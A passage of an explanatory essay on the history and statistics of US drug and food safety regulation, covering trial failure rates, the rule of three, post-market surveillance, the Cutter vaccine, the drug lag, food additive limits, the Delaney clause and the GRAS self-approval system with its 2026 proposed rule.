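Multiplying the four percentages in the table gives about 6.7 per cent, so roughly one programme in fifteen gets from phase I to approval. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the figure is based on 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, so a drug tested against three cancers that works in only one counts as two failures and one success. The rate was 7.9 per cent three years earlier, although *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) found that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025.

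In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) compiled 25 publications on drugs that entered human trials between 1963 and 2017. On average, about 90 per cent failed in the 1960s, 80 per cent in the 1980s and 91 per cent in the 2010s. Some of these researchers declare that they work for groups that campaign against animal testing, and a high failure rate supports their case. The older figures also come from small surveys of companies, and Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warn in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that earlier estimates may suffer from selection bias. But the data vendors, who do not oppose animal testing, report failure rates that are no lower.

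About nine in ten drugs that their developers thought good enough to test on people never reached the market. Some of these drugs might have worked. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77 per cent of failures to biology, mostly because the drug did too little good or too much harm, and the rest to business decisions and other causes. Counting only the biological failures, about seven in ten of the drugs that entered human trials in the 2010s disappointed their developers, who knew them best. These developers were trained scientists with a lot of money at stake, and they already had laboratory and animal results to go on.

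In the table, about 928 of every 1,000 programmes that enter phase I end before the company asks for approval, and the FDA's review stops only about six more. Carpenter and Ezell's account of incentives suggests that the FDA's veto still matters, because companies drop weak drugs themselves when they can see that they would not get them approved. A company that needs a regulator's permission will test more than it would have chosen to, and will follow the methods the regulator wants. It also has reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it has other drugs on the way and most of its profit will come from the newest ones.

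The drugs of 1938 to 1962 support this explanation. Companies in those years had to show safety but seldom had to show benefit, and about a third of the drugs they sold didn't work. They were presumably no worse at chemistry than later companies, but they had much less reason to run a trial that might force them to abandon a product.

### What a clean trial cannot rule out

Even a well-run trial can miss a rare harm, and a little arithmetic shows how rare. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. If a trial of n patients has no cases, we can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so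 we solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if none of n patients suffers a given harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about 3 in n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure therefore can't rule out a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, a trial of that size would see no cases more than a fifth of the time. If two million people then took the drug, about 1,000 of them would have liver failure.

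Real trials are usually less sensitive than this. Half of the 3,000 people may be in the comparison group, which leaves 1,500 on the drug and raises the limit to 1 in 500. The rule works best for harms that almost never happen without the drug. If a drug causes heart attacks, researchers have to detect a small excess over the number that would have happened anyway. The calculation also assumes that everyone can see all the data, which was not the case with the painkiller Vioxx. The same arithmetic limits what a set of tests with no failures can show about an AI model.

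A trial can also miss a harm because it leaves out the patients at risk. Thalidomide's effect on the fetus was not especially rare among women who took it at the wrong point in pregnancy, and a small study of such women could well have revealed it. Merrell had no such study, so the number of relevant patients was close to zero, and the rule is of no use when n is zero. Later trials had a similar gap. From 1977 to 1993, an FDA guideline excluded women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. This protected them during the trials but left doctors with less evidence about them when the drugs went on sale.

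As we would expect, many approved drugs turn out to have dangers that the trials missed. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For about a third of them, the maker later withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or the FDA added its most serious kind of warning to the label or issued a new safety alert.

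This result is less damning than it may sound, because only three of the drugs came off the market. A new warning often helps doctors identify patients who should avoid a drug that is still worth having for everyone else. But testing continues after a drug goes on sale, and the first few million customers are part of a larger and less careful experiment than the trials before approval. Making those trials ten times bigger would catch more of these harms, but it would also keep good drugs from patients for longer.

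### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, companies must tell the FDA about the adverse events they hear of, and since 1993 doctors and patients have been able to report them directly and voluntarily through MedWatch. The FDA can then change the label, restrict the drug's use or, rarely, have it withdrawn. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has looked to drug regulation for lessons about AI, describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defence when the agency's own review is too weak. In 1937, doctors in Tulsa noticed the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide before the FDA did.

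Voluntary reports work best for strange and sudden harms. If a healthy patient's liver fails a week after they start a new pill, their doctor may well report it. But a doctor has little reason to suspect the pill when a 70-year-old has a heart attack. Detecting that kind of harm takes another study, which the FDA often asks for when it approves a drug. It relies on such studies particularly for accelerated approval, which it formalised in 1992. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an encouraging sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must then show that patients really benefit.

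Many of these studies arrive late or not at all. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2014) found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of them, less than a third. Some of the other studies may have been under way, since a long trial can take more than five years, but doctors were still prescribing the drugs without the results.

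The likely reason is that the company already has the approval it wanted. Before approval, each month of missing evidence is a month without sales, so the company hurries. Afterwards the drug is earning money, and a new study can at best confirm what the label already claims and may contradict it. The FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but withdrawal is slow and would take it from patients who may depend on it. Kelsey had seen this problem in 1961, and recalled that withdrawing an approval was so tedious that it was better to settle every doubt beforehand.

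### Diethylene glycol again

The diethylene glycol poisonings of 1937 shaped American drug law, and the poison is well known in medicine, but it still kills children. In October 2022 the World Health Organization issued an alert about four Indian-made syrups after a cluster of deaths from kidney failure in Gambia. About 70 children died there, most of them under five. The manufacturer denied that its products were to blame. In 2025 more than 20 children died in India after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif, and a state laboratory found that diethylene glycol made up nearly half of the sample it tested.

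These deaths came about differently from those in 1937. Watkins chose diethylene glycol because he didn't know it was poisonous. Syrup makers now use safe solvents, such as glycerine or propylene glycol, but diethylene glycol is cheaper and looks much the same. It can get into a medicine when a supplier sells it under another name, or sells an industrial grade of solvent that contains it, and the manufacturer doesn't test the barrel. The children died because of much the same kind of mistake that killed the people who ate the Bradford sweets.

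Clinical trials cannot prevent this, because the formula that passed them may be safe. Preventing it requires checking what is in each batch. In the United States, the 1962 amendments also required drug factories to follow good manufacturing practice and gave the FDA more access to their records. A country can copy the American approval rules but lack the inspectors and laboratories to enforce the manufacturing rules. It can also protect only some customers. In 2023 India began requiring a government laboratory test for cough syrup before export, but not for syrup sold domestically.

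## Whether medicine does more good than harm

The reader who defended humanity's record in 2023 said medicine now seems to do more good than harm, which implies that it once did not. The historian David Wootton argues in *Bad Medicine* (2006) that doctors did more harm than good from the time of Hippocrates until 1865, when the surgeon Joseph Lister began using carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds.

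### Why doctors could not tell

For most of that time the standard treatments were bleeding, purging and vomiting, which weakened sick people and cured almost nothing. Wootton can't prove his claim with statistics because hardly anyone kept them. Doctors also had a few useful treatments, such as Peruvian bark for malaria and, from 1796, vaccination against smallpox. But he is probably right about the other treatments, and most of the doctors who used them thought they worked.

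They thought so because most illnesses get better without treatment. A doctor who bled a feverish patient and saw him recover a week later could not know what would have happened without the bleeding. Families also tended to send for the doctor when the patient was at his worst, so the next change was often an improvement. If the patient died, the doctor could say that the family had called him too late. To find out whether bleeding helped, doctors needed to compare patients who were bled with similar patients who were not.

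In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis compared 77 pneumonia patients according to how early in their illness doctors had bled them. Of those bled in the first four days, 44 per cent died, compared with 25 per cent of those bled later. This was not a fair test, because doctors may have bled the sickest patients soonest and because every patient was bled. Louis concluded only that bleeding did much less good than doctors believed, and many of them kept bleeding patients for decades.

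Vienna's maternity hospital provided a better comparison by accident. Its two clinics admitted women on alternate days, so their patients were much alike, but doctors and students staffed one and midwives the other. In 1846 about 11 per cent of the mothers died in the doctors' clinic and about 3 per cent in the midwives'. Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked there, concluded in 1847 that doctors were carrying something deadly from autopsies on their hands, and he made them wash in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate was about 1.3 per cent in both clinics.

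Many senior doctors rejected his explanation. He could not say how invisible matter killed people, he did not publish a full account until 1861, and if he was right, doctors had been killing their patients. By then the evidence was available in the hospital's own registers, which had shown the difference between the clinics for years.

### How much of our longer lives we owe to medicine

Americans born in 2000 could expect to live about thirty years longer than those born in 1900, but medicine may deserve only a little of the credit. The British doctor Thomas McKeown argued that medical discoveries made little difference to the decline in deaths in Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that better living standards explained most of it (summarised in Lutz and Kebede, *Education and Health*, 2018). Tuberculosis was his best example, because deaths from it had been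 falling for about a century before the first effective drug, streptomycin, arrived in the late 1940s.

McKeown reached his conclusion about living standards largely by ruling out medicine and most other causes, then crediting what was left to better food. The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had undervalued the local councils that built sewers and cleaned up the water. If Szreter is right, people did deliberately make life safer, but not mainly through doctors' treatments.

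The demographer Samuel Preston found that life expectancy rose during the twentieth century even among countries with the same income per person. He attributed this rise to medical progress and health care. Lutz and Kebede, however, think that education matters more than income, which makes it harder to tell what caused the gains that income doesn't explain.

McKeown's period also ended before most effective drugs existed. John Bunker, an American doctor, estimated medicine's contribution by using studies to work out how much each treatment lengthened life, then multiplying by the number of people who received it. He credited medical care with about five of the thirty years of life expectancy gained in the twentieth century, and with about half of the roughly seven gained since 1950. In 2006 David Cutler and colleagues calculated that American medical spending between 1960 and 2000 came to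 about $19,900 for each year of life gained. They assumed, based on studies of heart disease and newborn babies, that medical care accounted for half of the gain in life expectancy. In 2020 Cutler and other colleagues estimated medicine's share for 1990 to 2015 by going through causes of death. They credited drugs with 35 per cent of the gain, other medical care with 13 per cent, and public health, including less smoking, with 44 per cent.

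A 2007 study in Canada tracked the gap in early deaths between rich and poor neighbourhoods for 25 years after the country introduced universal health insurance. It separated deaths that medical care can usually prevent from other deaths. *The bio-psycho-social determinants of health* calls the results strongly suggestive, if not conclusive, evidence that the low opinion of modern medical care "may simply be wrong".

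McKeown was therefore mostly right about the nineteenth century, but his thesis is a poor guide to the period since 1950 and an especially poor one to vaccines.

### 154 million lives

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 146 million of them among children under five. It attributes 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality over those fifty years to vaccines, and 52 per cent of the fall in Africa.

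Nobody can count prevented deaths directly, so the researchers combined 22 models to compare the real world with one in which nobody had been vaccinated since 1974. The simplest models, used for diseases such as tetanus, work backwards from estimated deaths. Suppose that 10,000 people die of a disease in a country where vaccination has cut the risk of death by 80 per cent. Those deaths are a fifth of the 50,000 that would have occurred without the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented 40,000. For measles and polio, the models simulate how the infection spreads, because vaccinated children also protect the unvaccinated children around them.

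Measles vaccination accounts for 94 million of the 154 million, and that part rests on just two models. The researchers could not include all the uncertainty in the total, so it has no proper margin of error. They also work for or receive money from organisations that promote vaccination, and the World Health Organization paid for the study. But they call the estimate conservative. It allows for other improvements that made infections less deadly, and leaves out the eradication of smallpox and the vaccines against COVID-19. Even if the true figure were tens of millions lower, vaccines would still have done an enormous amount of good.

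### Deaths from drugs and mistakes

The harm that medicine does is also hard to count. In 1998 Jason Lazarou and colleagues combined 39 studies of American hospitals and estimated that about 106,000 patients had died in 1994 from reactions to drugs that had been used correctly. The studies were small, old and very different from one another. A later count from American death certificates found only about 300 such deaths a year. That is certainly far too low, because, as *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* explains, the standard codes for causes of death cover human and system failures badly. The true number lies between these two estimates, which are very far apart.

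Estimates of deaths from medical error vary almost as much. *The Ethics of Error in Medicine* lists the two best known, 44,000 to 98,000 American deaths a year from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, and a later figure of 250,000, which would make error the third leading cause of death. The Institute got its higher figure by extrapolating from a study of New York hospitals in 1984. In that study, 3.7 per cent of patients had an adverse event, 13.6 per cent of those patients died, and 58 per cent of adverse events were preventable. With 33.6 million hospital admissions a year, this gives:

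33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

The last step assumes that fatal events are as preventable as nonfatal ones. The calculation also counts each death as one that good care would have prevented, but many of these patients were already very ill.

The estimate of 250,000 came from a similar extrapolation and is hard to believe. About 700,000 people a year were dying in American hospitals at the time, so if the estimate were right, error would have caused more than a third of those deaths. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) reports that published estimates of the potentially preventable share of hospital deaths range from 6 to 27 per cent. Later reviewers cited in *The Ethics of Error in Medicine* put the share at 3 to 5 per cent.

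The main dispute is over what "preventable" means. Reviewers know that the patients died, which makes mistakes in their records easier to see, and reviewers often disagree. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked doctors to review deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 23 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable. But after the doctors also judged how long the patients would otherwise have lived, the researchers estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have survived three months or more in good cognitive health.

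Non-fatal harm is more common. *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)* cites a combined analysis of 70 studies in which 6 per cent of patients suffered preventable harm, and about an eighth of that harm was severe or fatal. Drugs were the largest source.

Modern medicine very likely has a large net benefit, even if the highest estimate of deaths from error is right. If error caused 250,000 deaths a year, or 9.5 per cent of all American deaths, and each victim lost ten years of life, it would shorten the average life by about a year. The loss per victim is probably less than ten years, given what Hayward and Hofer found. Bunker estimates that medical care adds five years to the average life. Still, tens of thousands of Americans may be dying each year from their medical care.

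### The Cutter vaccine

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which manufacturers made by killing the virus with formaldehyde. A trial involving more than a million children the year before had shown that it worked. Within about two weeks of the licensing, doctors reported polio in children who had just had the injection.

The cases had a pattern that natural polio would not have produced. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, paralysis appeared four to ten days after the injection and usually began in the injected arm. All the early patients had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories of California, and the cases clustered in the states that had used it most. Idaho usually had about 11 cases between April and June but had 88 that year.

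About 120,000 doses of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus, and the infection spread from vaccinated children to their families and neighbours. The same source reports 10 deaths and 164 people with severe paralysis, while *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 10 deaths but gives 200 people permanently disabled. The contaminated batches had passed the required safety tests. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, gives several causes, including that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process for killing the virus. Clumps of material could shield some virus from the formaldehyde used to kill it, and a small sample from a large batch could easily contain no live virus.

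Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, at the government's request. In May the government suspended the whole programme while it inspected every manufacturer. It then required larger test samples, better filtration to remove the clumps, and proof that a company could make several good batches in a row. Federal officials also began collecting reports from every state of polio in vaccinated people.

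The vaccine was sound, as Salk's trial had shown, so the remedy was to control each batch, as it is for contaminated cough syrup. Vaccination resumed, and polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Ending vaccination permanently would have done far more harm than Cutter did. But the live virus was easy to trace because the paralysis was conspicuous, came soon after the injection and started in the injected arm. A contaminant that caused cancer twenty years later would have been much harder to find.

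### The cost of caution

Sick people can also die because a useful drug arrives late or companies never develop it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much of this harm came from the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

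Peltzman fitted a model to data from before the law, using prescription sales and spending on doctors to predict how many new drugs would appear each year. For the years after the law, the model predicted about 41 a year, roughly 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. To estimate how much money patients had been wasting on useless drugs, he looked at how demand for new drugs changed over time. He reasoned that if doctors had been fooled into prescribing useless drugs, demand should have dropped as they learned better. It hardly dropped, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

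Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that Peltzman estimated the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10 per cent tax on drugs.

Peltzman's method of measuring waste is the weakest part of his argument. He assumed that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works, but about a third of the older drugs had failed the FDA's review. He did check his conclusion against the ratings of experts, who classed fewer than a tenth of new compounds as ineffective. These figures may differ partly because the FDA reviewed thousands of formulations, including many mixtures of older drugs, while Peltzman concentrated on new compounds.

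Like McKeown, Peltzman credits one favoured cause with everything his model left unexplained. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway, and the discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, but Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of such drugs showed a decline.

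Britain is a useful comparison because it had similar companies under looser rules. New compounds became scarcer in several European countries too, which suggests that the law was not the only cause. But the United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and about half as many in 1966–71. The law probably caused much of that change, though probably not the whole decline that Peltzman attributed to it.

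William Wardell, a pharmacologist, called the American delay a "drug lag" and studied which drugs Americans lacked. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one skeptical official could block them. Britain had practolol and oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when the American alternative was unsafe for them. In 1973 the FDA told Congress that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. A year later the head of its drugs bureau, testifying alongside Wardell, said the agency would modify that statement. But practolol, one of the best examples of the drug lag, turned out to pose the kind of danger the FDA was trying to avoid. British doctors found that it could cause serious eye damage and scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

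Politicians have more reason to worry about dangerous drugs than about delayed ones. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had come two years sooner, so they can't appear before a committee as an injured child can. People now make the same point about delays to AI. Delay can still do harm. *Peltzman Revisited* calculates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

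### How strict the test should be

Chance can make a useless drug look effective in a trial, or an effective drug look useless. The usual rule lets a useless drug pass a trial 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) proposes setting this rate separately for each disease, to minimise the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

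They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. For pancreatic cancer, they put the harm of rejecting an effective drug at 0.71 per patient, based on American figures for death and disability. They put the harm from the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07, the average for medical treatment, and assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working. If α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that an effective one fails, the expected harm per patient after the trial is:

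½ × α × 0.07 + ½ × β × 0.71

The best trial in their model has 1,027 patients in each group. With a trial of that size, their formulas give these results:

| Useless drugs approved (α) | Effective drugs rejected (β) | Expected harm per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (usual rule) | 19.1% | 0.069 |
| 27.9% (their optimum) | 1.2% | 0.014 |

The usual rule does almost five times as much harm, nearly all of it to patients who never get a drug that works. For prostate cancer, which is rated at only 0.05, the best threshold is 1.2 per cent, stricter than the usual rule. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives best thresholds of 23.9–27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

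The principle is sensible, but the figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on generous assumptions. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would be about 8 per cent. The best threshold would also be about 8 or 9 per cent if the drug were a cure but had only a one in ten chance of working. With both changes, it would be about 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual rule. One in ten is too pessimistic for most drugs that reach their final trial, since more than half of programmes pass that stage. But a looser threshold would encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would reduce the odds that a new drug works.

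### Faster approval since 2025

The FDA has recently moved towards faster approval. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target of reviewing them in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's decision to describe this earlier knowledge as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. Montazerhodjat and Lo used a simple starting point of this kind, even odds, and their results show how much the choice can matter.

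In February 2026 the FDA's leaders wrote that they would by default require one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two the agency had usually expected. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5 per cent threshold, but a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. The FDA had often accepted a single trial for cancers and rare diseases, where the case for taking more risk is strongest. Making a single trial the default extends that risk to milder diseases, for which Montazerhodjat and Lo's method gives a stricter test.

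The vouchers have shortened some reviews, but it is too early to know whether any of these changes has improved patients' health. The first approval under the scheme, in December 2025, was for American production of a long-established antibiotic, so it barely tested rapid review of new drugs. In Nicholas Downing's study of approved drugs, the first serious safety action typically came about four years after approval. Drugs that the FDA had reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer of these actions than others, perhaps because their evidence was clearer. Drugs approved on early signs of benefit or close to a review deadline had about twice as many as others.

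## Food additives and trans fat

A drug that harms some patients may still be worth selling because it saves others. A food dye has little benefit to set against its risks, so American law requires additives to be safe but not beneficial. Since 1958, companies have needed FDA approval to add a new substance to food unless it is exempt. The main exemption now covers thousands of ingredients. For decades it also covered partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of trans fat. Trans fat probably killed far more people than all the poisonings described so far.

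### How much is safe to eat every day

Toxicologists usually start by giving groups of rats or mice different daily doses of an additive, sometimes for most of the animals' lives, and comparing them with animals that get none. They take the highest dose at which they see no harm and divide it by 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount that a person should be able to eat safely every day for life. The 100 combines a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals with another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

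For the sweetener aspartame, an international committee of experts took 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight as the highest harmless daily dose in rats. The limit for people is therefore:

4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 mg per kg of body weight per day

A 70 kg adult can have 40 × 70 = 2,800 mg a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 mg, so this adult would reach the limit at between 9 and 14 cans. A 20 kg child would reach their own limit at three or four. Regulators then compare the limit with surveys of what people eat. The FDA typically looks at someone who eats more of the additive than 90 per cent of its consumers do. If that person stays under the limit, the additive passes.

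Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the number 100 as a rule of thumb in 1954. It has to allow for a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that none of the 50 rats in a group develops a certain disease. By the rule of three, the true rate at that dose could still be as high as 6 per cent. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, and people are no more sensitive than rats, a hundredth of the dose could still harm six people in every 10,000. The real risk is probably zero for the many poisons that do nothing below some threshold, because the body can break down small amounts or repair the damage. But this calculation can't show whether a substance has such a threshold.

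It also treats each additive as if it were the only one people ate. Two preservatives that strain the liver in the same way could each stay below their limits but do harm together. The 1958 law required the FDA to consider the cumulative effect of related substances. But the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reviewed 877 safety assessments that companies had sent to the agency and reported in 2020 that only one had considered this effect in a meaningful way.

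Animal tests can also miss slow diseases. A rat lives for two or three years, which is long enough to grow a tumour, but rats rarely get the clogged arteries that cause most human heart attacks. Tests can also find only the kinds of harm that researchers measure. In 2013 Thomas Neltner, a chemical engineer and lawyer who has campaigned for stricter rules, and several colleagues looked for the tests behind the chemicals that companies add directly to American food. They found feeding studies good enough to estimate a safe amount for fewer than a quarter of the chemicals, and data on reproduction or development for about 7 per cent.

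### The clause on cancer

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 put the burden of proving safety on the company, as Congress had done for drugs twenty years earlier. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had held hearings on chemicals in food, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal".

Under the Delaney clause, regulators can't set a safe limit by dividing an animal dose by 100. An additive that causes tumours in rats at an enormous dose is illegal however little of it people eat. This was reasonable in 1958, when scientists couldn't say whether any dose of a carcinogen was harmless. It became harder to defend as laboratories tested more substances at high doses and chemists learned to detect smaller traces. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the matching clause for colourings made no exception for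 trivial risks. The FDA had estimated that one of the dyes in the case, Orange No. 17, posed a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion.

The clause could also lead to bans on additives that don't cause cancer in people. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The public objected, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process peculiar to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

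The FDA took 35 years to do what the clause required with Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye used in sweets and cocktail cherries. Studies in the 1980s found that high doses caused thyroid tumours in male rats. In 1990 the agency banned the dye in cosmetics and in medicines for the skin. It said it would also revoke the dye's approval for food, which was legally separate, but it didn't. Companies could still put the dye in children's sweets for the next three decades. Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022, and it revoked the approval in January 2025, giving food companies until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

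Even then the FDA did not think the dye gave people cancer. It said the tumours in male rats came from a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, but that the law required a ban anyway. The delay therefore probably hurt few people, if any. It is still a bad sign about enforcement, because the agency had accepted this legal requirement in 1990.

Potassium bromate, which bakers use to strengthen dough, shows how uneven the law is. It also causes tumours in rats, but it remains permitted because the FDA had allowed it in flour before 1958, which means it isn't legally a "food additive" and the Delaney clause doesn't apply. The risk may be small, since baking breaks most of it down. In 1991 the agency asked bakers to stop using it but didn't require them to.

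### Ingredients that companies approve themselves

The 1958 law exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, legislators were thinking of ingredients such as salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, for which requiring safety trials would have made little sense. But the law did not require the experts to work for the government, or require companies to tell anyone what the experts had decided.

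In the early years companies usually asked the FDA for an opinion, hoping to get their substances on its GRAS list. The list included cyclamate, a sweetener that turned out to cause cancer in rodents. *Secret Ingredients*, a 2013 article, recounts that the FDA banned cyclamate and President Nixon ordered the agency to review the whole list, of which it reviewed 422 substances. The FDA then began examining new GRAS claims in public, where it invited comments and ruled on each claim. This process was voluntary and slow, and in 1997 the agency, short of staff, proposed to replace it with a notice system. Under that system, which is also voluntary, a company sends in its reasoning and the FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient.

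A "no questions" letter expressly leaves the judgement with the company and is not an approval. If the FDA has questions, the company can ask it to stop evaluating the notice. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) notes that some products stayed on the market after companies had done this. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) explains that a company can also skip the notice, choose its own experts, decide that an ingredient is safe and start selling it without informing the FDA. It is hard to see how experts could generally recognise an ingredient as safe if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

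An *Erratum* (2013) to the same article gives the best available count of who made these judgements. Of an estimated 4,646 GRAS substances in American food in January 2011, the FDA had judged 944, about a fifth. A panel run by the flavour industry's trade association had judged 2,702, and individual manufacturers about 1,000. The last figure is a guess because it includes judgements for which companies sent no notice.

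Neltner and colleagues examined the people behind the judgements in a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took all 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012 and recorded who had decided that the ingredient was safe:

| Who judged the ingredient safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
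| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that an independent body chose | 0% |

The panels drew on a small group of experts. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and at least one of the ten busiest experts sat on more than three-quarters of them. An expert who depends on repeat invitations has a reason not to raise objections. Ten years later, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) concluded that the conflicts of interest had persisted.

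These studies do not show that the experts were wrong about any particular ingredient, and many of the ingredients were probably harmless. The ingredients in the 451 notices likely had stronger safety evidence than those never submitted, since a company with a weak case had no reason to show it to the FDA. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, so the important difference is that an FDA reviewer then examines their data and can refuse approval.

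### Tara flour

In spring 2022 Daily Harvest, an American frozen-meal delivery company, began selling a lentil and leek dish containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a Peruvian tree. Customers reported stomach pain and signs of liver damage, and the company recalled the dish in June. Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026) reports that about 470 people fell ill and that nearly forty clients of the law firm behind the blog had their gallbladders removed.

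Daily Harvest investigated and identified tara flour as the cause. The FDA asked for records showing that the company had judged the flour safe, but received none. Nobody had ever sent the agency a notice about tara flour either. A mill in Peru had sold it to an importer in Colorado, who sold it to a manufacturer in Minnesota, and each apparently assumed it was ordinary food. The law already required the importer to verify what it bought.

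As with the Cutter vaccine, the illnesses came on quickly and were easy to trace, but regulators took longer to decide whether the flour was legal. Canada told companies to stop selling tara flour in September 2023. The FDA announced in May 2024 that the flour was not GRAS and that food containing it was illegal, almost two years after the recall, according to National Law Review's *FDA Concludes Tara Flour Not GRAS*.

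### The proposed federal rule

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore a rule that would end self-approval. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* reports that the agency sent a draft to the White House budget office in December 2025. The FDA published the proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, on 11 August 2026 and set 9 December as the deadline for comments. In early December 2026 it was still a proposal, with no effective date.

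The FDA's proposed rule on ingredients "generally recognized as safe" would require a company to send the agency a notice explaining why an ingredient is safe, how the company makes it and how much of it people are likely to eat. The FDA would have 45 days to check that the notice was complete, and then up to 360 days to review the ingredient. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) distinguishes the completeness check from a judgment of the ingredient. The company could sell the ingredient during both steps. For ingredients already on sale, the company would have a year to file a short form without safety data.

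Under the proposal, a company that sent no notice could also keep selling. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that the missing notice would be only one factor in the FDA's decision about which ingredients to investigate. Before the proposal was published, Food Processing had described a much tougher rule that would have treated ingredients without a notice as unapproved additives. Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026) reports that FDA officials stressed at an October webinar that they were keeping the exemption from approval.

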